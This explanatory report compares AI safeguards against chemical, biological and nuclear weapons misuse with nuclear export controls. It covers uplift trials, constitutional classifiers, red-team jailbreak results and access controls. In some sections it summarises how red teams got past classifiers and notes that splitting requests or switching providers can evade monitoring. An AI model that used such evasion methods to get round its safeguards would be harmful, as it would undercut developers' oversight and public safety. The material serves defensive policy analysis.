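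Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. A model has CB-2 capabilities if a well-resourced team working on a new weapon could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

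In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) applied these thresholds to Mythos 5, one of the models that the American government briefly put under export licensing that month. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, although it said it was hard to be fully confident that the model passed the threshold. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty about CB-2.

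Anthropic made these judgements about its own products and has a commercial interest in finding that it can release a model, although it published several results that suggest caution. The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise on protecting crops against an invented plant disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and three of the six teams included a plant disease specialist. Two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all three that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours.

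Anthropic concluded that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But there were only six teams and all of them had the model, so the exercise can't show how they would have ranked without it. The graders also estimated the time saved rather than measuring it, and nobody tested the teams' written strategies in a laboratory or a field.

In another exercise, five three-person teams planned a catastrophic biological scenario. They reported moderate to high uplift from the model at most stages, with the least at acquiring and producing the agent, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Chemists who tested the model found that it could not solve the problems of scaling up. Anthropic's reviewers also reported that the model was weak at original ideas, made confident errors and sometimes carried out a plan after noticing a flaw in it. Its main strengths were planning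 and combining published knowledge, so people without access to materials or production would still have been stuck.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports a more reassuring result from a much larger trial, in which 527 teams acted as attackers and experts graded their work blind. Uplift was below the study's threshold overall, slightly above it for radiological weapons, and of least concern for biological ones. The finding depends on where that threshold lies, and Anthropic defines its thresholds differently, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

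### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Specialists disagree about whether a lack of laboratory skill will continue to keep people from making dangerous biological agents. A lack of tacit knowledge slowed some nuclear weapons programmes, and many biologists expect the same in their field. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a dangerous agent involves much more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. When a delicate experiment fails, someone has to work out why and fix it, which a textbook alone doesn't teach.

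The Active Site trial is the best evidence for this view. Its participants had a laboratory and capable models without classifiers, yet hardly any completed the core tasks. They also preferred YouTube, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, by contrast, argue in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025) that safety assessments wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They think people can put the necessary steps into words, and a model can then guide someone through them. In the version RAND published that December, they cite the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, they also found that current models could accurately guide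 a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can do difficult chemistry, but it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and similar attempts that failed would be less well known. Growing living cells and viruses may also require different skills. Accurate guidance from a model is better evidence, but it shows only that the model can describe the steps correctly. Active Site tested whether novices could carry out a related set of steps with a model's help, and most could not.

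Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, have since worked with RAND to review those novices' conversations with the models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that the models often gave wrong advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier to the novices' success. They contrast a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong materials and method with a 2026 model that recommended the right ones. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, had also said that the models gave plausible but wrong answers that doomed participants' efforts.

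If they are right, explicit knowledge was part of the bottleneck, and that kind of knowledge improves with almost every new model. Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The high success rate in cell culture partly supports them, since people learned a supposedly tacit skill from the internet in a few weeks. The low completion rate for the core tasks counts against them, unless wrong advice explains most of it.

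Unlike a textbook or a blueprint, a model can also look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which is part of what a mentor does. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would help settle the dispute. If novices received accurate advice and still rarely finished, practical skill would be the more likely barrier. If many more of them finished, wrong advice had probably been holding them back. Until then, the evidence that newer models give better advice is a reason to expect more uplift in the laboratory, but it does not show how much.

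### Novices, trained groups and states

A lone novice needs help with nearly everything, including choosing a method, getting materials, doing the laboratory work and noticing mistakes. A model can supply much of the information but cannot do the manual work, and novices are the least able to tell when the model is wrong. Montgomery similarly argues that those who seek outside help with nuclear technology are often the least able to use it.

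A small group with scientific training can already do basic laboratory work and check a model's answers. It is more likely to get stuck when the project needs expertise that no member has. A model could fill that gap, as it may have done in Anthropic's crop exercise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Anthropic likewise found that the model was more useful to testers with more expertise. If so, a trial with novices may miss the people AI helps most. METR argues that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, though it acknowledges that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new.

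A state can hire trained staff and build laboratories, so help with routine work would save it time and money but would rarely determine whether it succeeded. Anthropic considers rare expert talent the limiting factor for new weapons, and even a rich government may struggle to recruit such experts. A model that replaced them would therefore matter more to a state than to a novice, who could do little with it.

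A state may still obtain a model that refuses its requests. Anthropic thought that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model's weights, but it did not think such states were prioritising this. A policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) argues that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to rely on deterrence against a state programme.

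Novices are only one source of risk, so even a large uplift for them might change the total risk by less. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. This figure is a rough guide at best, because the forecasters had greatly overestimated how many people would complete the original trial.

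### How the bottleneck moves

The bottleneck can also move as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has two hard steps, planning and laboratory work, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, so the whole project has a 1 per cent chance. If a model raises the chance of successful planning to 80 per cent, the project's chance rises to 8 per cent. Perfect planning could now raise that only to 10 per cent, while perfect laboratory work could raise it to 80 per cent, so laboratory work has become the bottleneck.

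The developer still has reason to restrict help with planning. If the person could find no substitute, withholding that help would bring the chance back down to 1 per cent. But if another model offered the same help, the substitution rule would apply, and the developer would do better to concentrate on the laboratory step.

Automation could also make some laboratory work easier. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading AI systems match or exceed human experts on a set of tasks that combine biology and software. In a real laboratory, one of OpenAI's smaller models wrote and ran instructions for a robot that successfully assembled DNA. Such a robot would reduce the manual skill a person needs, as machines that copy DNA already do. The person would still have to buy or rent the robot from a supplier, so equipment might become a more useful chokepoint as skill becomes a weaker one.

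Laboratory evidence lags behind these changes. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. METR says companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. It suggests running such trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. It also recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because reliable classifiers probably take months to develop.

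## AI safeguards aimed at bottleneck steps, 2025–2026

Developers have had to decide what their models should refuse before anyone knew for certain where harmful projects stall. In May 2025 Anthropic began using stronger protections for some of its models. Its policy required them when a model reached a danger threshold, or when the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below one. The measures that govern use target "specific categories of misuse", mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most requests fall outside these categories, but each category covers a whole subject rather than a single step.

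### Designing a narrow safeguard

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from a model below a chosen level. Combining this proposal with Anthropic's published methods gives a six-step procedure.

1. **Describe the actor and the pathway.** The example is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way.
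2. **Find where help matters.** Specialists estimate how likely such a person is to succeed after a given amount of time, with the model and without it. They can draw on capability tests and on trials like Active Site's.
3. **Define prohibited and permitted content.** The developer writes both lists in plain language.
4. **Test the safeguards.** A red team (people who attack a system so that its owner can fix it) tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how long this takes, and runs ordinary conversations through the system to count false alarms.
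5. **Estimate the remaining uplift.** If getting past the safeguards takes longer than the model's help would save, a person gains nothing by trying. Otherwise the developer estimates how many people would still put in the time, and compares the risk with what it would be if the model had never come out.
6. **Revise.** The red team keeps working after release, and the developer repairs faults or restricts access before the estimated risk passes the chosen level. The example allows a month for this.

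The estimate of remaining uplift is the least reliable part, because nobody has good data on how long would-be attackers persist. Clymer and colleagues base this estimate partly on surveys of specialists.

A developer who wants to protect a bottleneck also has to decide how much weight to give each test request. If a red team gets answers to nine easy requests but not to the one hard request, it has gained little, yet a simple count would make the safeguards look almost useless. The same count would make them look excellent if the team got an answer only to the hard request.

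### Classifiers with a written scope

Anthropic's best-documented safeguard is a pair of classifiers described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained them from a written set of rules that they call a constitution. Their published example, on chemical weapons, prohibits conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most tightly controlled list. It also prohibits help with evading controls on those chemicals. The permitted list includes medicines, batteries, cooking, school laboratory work and "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons". Sharma and colleagues consider this list essential because the classifiers learn from it not to refuse ordinary chemistry.

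These rules are narrow in subject but cover every stage of a weapons project, from getting materials to using the weapon. A developer that doesn't know which stage is the bottleneck has good reason to cover them all. Doing so also does little harm to legitimate users, few of whom need detailed advice on Schedule 1 chemicals.

To train the classifiers, the researchers had a model without safety training write requests and answers for each category on both lists, then translated and rephrased these examples to make them more varied. One classifier reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model produces it, estimates after each word fragment how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if that likelihood gets too high. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, so the researchers first capped the false alarms on ordinary conversations,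 then picked the settings that caught the most attacks within the cap.

The main concern was universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. A novice needs detailed, reliable answers at many points in a project and can't easily check them, so getting an occasional answer is much less useful than having a method that nearly always works.

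In the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying to get it to answer ten questions. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten, even though an answer counted as a success with only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

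An improved version, with the chemical-weapons rules, blocked over 95 per cent of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Running costs rose by 23.7 per cent. With rules covering a wider range of weapons, the improved version wrongly flagged about 1.7 per cent of traffic. The two sets of rules differ in more than breadth, but the gap is what one would expect if a wider scope obstructs more legitimate work.

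In the 2025 tests, people had attacked the version that refused far too much, while the usable version had faced only automated attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test on a single later system. That system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of attacks nobody got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. The paper also corrects the earlier findings with further tests of classifiers like those of 2025. After an average of 27 hours' work, attackers found four jailbreaks that drew answers to every target question in at least half the usual detail.

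Most of these researchers worked for Anthropic, although outsiders carried out many of the attacks. Sharma and colleagues found that long, general answers could get high grades without being of much practical use, so some of the apparent leaks may have been harmless.

### The model of N steps

Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial blocking would hinder a whole project. Their model multiplies the chances of success at each step, as in the three-step bottleneck example, but allows any number of steps, N. A person must complete every step and has one try at each. The chance of completing a step is 95 per cent with a fully detailed answer, 50 per cent with half the detail, and 5 per cent otherwise.

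An unguarded model always gives full detail. For the guarded model, they used the record of their most successful red teamer, and assumed a 60 per cent chance of full detail and a 40 per cent chance of half. The average chance of completing a step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

Over 50 steps, a person with the unguarded model has a 0.95<sup>50</sup> chance of success, or about 7.7 per cent. With the guarded model, the average chance is 0.77<sup>50</sup>, or about two in a million, which is about 36,000 times lower. Sharma and colleagues report a larger median reduction of 100,000 times. The median reflects a typical attempt, which gets half detail at 20 of the 50 steps, and each of those steps divides the chance of success by 1.9. A few attempts happen to get full detail much more often, which raises the average chance.

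They call the model illustrative and acknowledge several simplifications. Real steps depend on one another and differ in difficulty, and success doesn't come in three fixed levels. People can also recover from a mistake by asking again, and real attackers may not resemble red teamers. They believe the 60 per cent figure overstates attackers' abilities, since it comes from the best of more than a hundred participants, who also received feedback on which answers were good enough.

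Two of the simplifications matter a lot. The table keeps the paper's chances for a single try but changes the project. In the last three rows, a person can do 49 of the steps without help, and only one step is hard.

| Project | Success, unguarded model | Success, guarded model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 equal steps, one try at each (the paper's case) | 7.7% | 0.0002% | about 36,000 times |
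| 50 equal steps, three independent tries at each | 99% | 54% | about 1.8 times |
| One hard step, safeguards leak at the average rate | 95% | 77% | about 1.2 times |
| One hard step, safeguards allow half detail | 95% | 50% | 1.9 times |
| One hard step, safeguards allow nothing useful | 95% | 5% | 19 times |

The 36,000-fold reduction comes from a small handicap repeated over fifty steps. Allowing three tries at each step removes nearly all of the reduction. This assumption favors the attacker, because failed laboratory work uses up time and materials, and a novice may not notice the failure. But a patient attacker would still get some benefit from retrying.

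When only one step is hard, the safeguards' effect can't build up over many steps, so the result depends on how well they work at that one. Leaks that hardly matter in the 50-step model would then be serious. The red-team results show that protection can be uneven. Red-teamers got past the safeguards on the most resistant of the ten questions in only four reports, and on the easiest in more than thirty. A developer would want the most resistant question to be the one about the hard step. Sharma and colleagues accordingly recommend testing with questions that malicious people would actually need answered.

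AI answers may also be of little help with the hard step, as Active Site's trial suggests for some laboratory work. If a perfect answer raised the chance of success only from 5 to 10 per cent, a perfect safeguard could at most halve that chance.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic's specialists could use a public treaty to write rules about chemical weapons, but the people who know which details about nuclear weapons are most sensitive work for the government, and much of what they know is restricted data. In April 2024 the company began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that is responsible for the American nuclear arsenal. NNSA staff spent a year testing Anthropic's models in a secure environment, then drew up a list of indicators for telling worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine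 or policy.

A list of forbidden topics can reveal which information matters, much as the Smyth Report revealed secrets by omission. The NNSA therefore wrote its indicators at a classification level that let it share them with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which it announced in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic could not share its users' conversations for testing, so it generated artificial ones, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

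Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying test prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying. In real use, conversations about nuclear weapons of any kind are rare. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. If all the figures come from a set of about that size, only some 80 prompts were harmless, and the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4 per cent.

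The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real traffic. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's red team, who had not been told it was running. Anthropic has not published a detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many real attempts the classifier missed.

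| Safeguard | Attacks stopped in tests | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers, 2025 | No report answered all ten questions, even in half detail | Most of the 44% of traffic refused |
| Chemical-weapons classifiers, 2025 | Over 95% of automated attempts | 0.38 points more refusals |
| Later classifiers, 2026 | No full-detail answers to all eight questions | At most 0.05% of traffic |
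| Nuclear classifier, 2025 | 94.8% of worrying test prompts | None in tests, some in real use |

Even at the lowest of these rates, most flags are false alarms if real attempts are rare. Suppose that 10 conversations in a million are harmful and that a classifier catches them all. If it flags 0.05 per cent of traffic, it flags 500 conversations, and 490 of them are innocent. An innocent user who is refused loses one answer, which is tolerable. Banning an account or calling the police on the same evidence would be much worse, so a developer needs further review before doing either.

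### Removing training data

A classifier works outside the model, so it offers no protection once someone runs a copy of the model without it. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, and this protection stays with the model when other people download it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, describes in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) how developers could use keyword filters or trained classifiers to find and remove documents such as detailed protocols for engineering pathogens.

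The nearest nuclear equivalent to filtering training data is secrecy, such as the classification of centrifuge research in 1960. Both require deciding in advance what is dangerous. An AI developer has to decide before training the model, and so before anyone can test it. If the developer misses something, it can't easily fix the omission later. Sharma and colleagues prefer classifiers partly because they can edit the written rules and retrain a classifier without changing the model.

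Filtering should work best where the missing knowledge is in a few specialised documents that no legitimate task requires. Much of biology isn't like this. The Frontier Model Forum points out that knowledge of pathogens also supports work on vaccines, and that a model may develop a dangerous capability by combining information from harmless sources. The Forum doesn't give a measured success rate for filtering.

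A related method, unlearning, is meant to remove knowledge after training. Developers could wait for test results before using it, but the forum warns that others may be able to reverse it with fairly modest effort. Both methods also remove the knowledge for every user, so a developer that wanted to help an approved vaccine laboratory would have to keep a second, unfiltered model for it.

### Access for verified users

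Some requests are dangerous only if the wrong person makes them. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to defeat a vaccine might ask the same question about how antibodies recognise a virus. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that developers check who is asking. Specialists would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a credential for each. When an answer fell into a restricted category, the system would look up whether the user had that credential, then answer, refuse or keep a closer record.

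In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, anyone can access basic knowledge, but users must prove their identity for some laboratory protocols and hold a biosafety certificate for the riskiest material. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. The certificates already exist because governments license laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

For requests that developers already refuse, identity verification clearly benefits researchers, who can either prove who they are or accept the refusal as before. Verification is harder to justify for material that models now give to anyone, because restricting it would inconvenience legitimate users, although perhaps not many. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for everything related to pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries.

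Someone can also split harmful work into many requests that each look harmless, which defeats a system that judges each request only by its content. Verification can help if the system refuses ambiguous requests by default, because the person then needs a genuine credential, however carefully the requests are worded. That credential also ties the requests to a name, which may deter some people and would help investigators afterwards.

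Checking credentials can confirm who someone is but not what they intend. Khan had a legitimate job in the Netherlands before he gave Urenco's designs to Pakistan. Verification would therefore work better against outsiders and novices than against trained people with a reason to be in a laboratory, who may also be the people a model helps most.

Wybitul's scheme is a proposal, and no one has measured how well it would work. Anthropic runs a small manual version, in which staff check an organisation's legitimacy, compliance record and information security before giving it a model without these output classifiers.

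### Comparing the rules with nuclear practice

Taken together, these safeguards resemble the nuclear export rules quite closely.

| Nuclear rule | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger list | Written list of prohibited content | Buyers can have listed items if they accept inspection, but ordinary users can't have prohibited content on any terms |
| Dual-use list and checks on the buyer | Ambiguous requests and checks on the user | Officials can measure a lathe's accuracy, while a classifier has to interpret language |
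| Catch-all control | Account monitoring | An exporter may see one order, while a developer can see months of conversations |
| Rule against undercutting | Common standards for developers | Suppliers must consult before selling what another has refused, and developers have no such duty |

Prohibited content is closer to the enrichment and reprocessing plants that suppliers were reluctant to sell even under inspection. Once a model has given an answer, nobody can inspect it, count it or take it back, and the recipient can pass it to anyone.

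An ambiguous request to an AI model raises the same question as an application to export a lathe, which is whether the stated use makes sense for the person asking. Licensing officers can take weeks to decide and ask for documents, while a model's users expect an answer in seconds. Nuclear suppliers also publish their thresholds, so a toolmaker knows beforehand whether a machine needs a licence. AI developers publish only general categories and keep the details of their classifiers secret to avoid helping attackers, so a chemist can't tell in advance which questions a model will refuse.

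Account monitoring works like a catch-all control because it can detect a suspicious pattern even when no single request breaks a rule. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to misuse its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons (PBS News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026). The company chose what to disclose, so the announcement is little help in estimating how much misuse it missed. Developers are better placed than the exporters who had to apply the 2004 catch-all rule, because developers see what customers ask as well as what they buy. But a customer can divide a project between several companies so that each sees only part of it, as Khan's network did with governments.

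Common standards are mainly voluntary. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its own within months of its first, and that some companies have since added classifiers for biological weapons. But in *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues found that the cost of defeating the safeguards on leading models varied more than a hundredfold between developers. They point out that someone refused by one model could try others.

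Under the substitution rule, the strictest developer's safeguards then do little more than put an attacker to the trouble of switching to a competitor. Competitors' weaker safeguards limit what its own can achieve, as French or German sales once limited the effect of American restraint. Nuclear suppliers dealt with this problem by notifying each other when they refused an export. Developers could similarly notify each other of banned accounts, but they would be sharing people's names and conversations, which are more private than an order for a machine tool.

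### Falling costs and open-weight models

A deeper objection is that AI capabilities don't stay scarce. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two things a government might want to control: the frontier, meaning whatever the best model can do at a given time, and a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen. The frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach, and only a few developers can afford it. The first model with a fixed capability may also be very expensive to train, but the cost of matching that model then falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

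She asks readers to imagine that building a bomb took less and less uranium, enriched to a lower and lower degree. At first governments could watch the large stocks and the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year. AI has developed in this way, although nuclear technology hasn't.

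Open-weight models make the problem more urgent. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that they lag the best closed models by about four months. That estimate is for general capability, and the lag in biology or chemistry may differ. Most individuals would also have to rent the hardware to run a very large model. Still, if an open-weight model gives the same help four months later, a safeguard on the closed model delays access to that help by about four months. If a developer waited for a trial as long as Active Site's before restricting a capability, open-weight models might already have it by the time the trial ended.

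Toner calls the time between the first dangerous model and its widely available equivalents an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to prepare. For biology, she suggests measures such as DNA screening, disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment and faster vaccine production. She supports limited efforts to lengthen the buffer, including keeping the most advanced models closed for a while, and opposes only attempts to restrict a capability permanently. She concedes that the buffer may be too short.

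If she is right, a narrow safeguard with a fixed list of prohibited content would increasingly block help that people could get elsewhere, obstructing researchers for little benefit. The case for refusal is always strongest for the newest capabilities, which no open-weight model yet has. The revision step in the design procedure would then have to remove entries as well as add them, as the nuclear suppliers have done with outdated items. But a company that removes an entry takes the blame if something goes wrong, so lists may tend to grow, as CoCom's did.

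### The cost to legitimate researchers

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell call the conflict between safety and usefulness the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". Restrictions on what a model can do come early in the chain that leads to harm, so they tend to be blunter than measures that limit the damage or punish the offender. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer the later measures. They think capability restrictions are most justified when the possible harm is very large, other measures don't work well enough alone, and the developer can aim the restriction precisely. Weapons that could kill thousands of people clearly meet the first condition.

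Precision is harder to judge, because an average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused more often. People studying viruses will probably be refused more than people planning holidays. If the overall rate is 0.05 per cent and every flag fell on the 0.85 per cent of queries that Wybitul links to pathogens, about one in seventeen of those queries would be refused. That is a worst case, since the classifiers also cover other weapons and some flags are correct. However, Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions.

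Verification would help some of these researchers more than others. A scientist at a well-known university can prove an affiliation in minutes, while one at a small laboratory may have no certificate that an American company recognises, especially in a country that doesn't issue them. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and reviewing such cases by hand. Nuclear suppliers faced a similar complaint about unequal access from developing countries, which saw the export rules as a way for rich states to keep useful technology to themselves. Verification also links people's names to their questions, creating records that someone could leak or use for surveillance.
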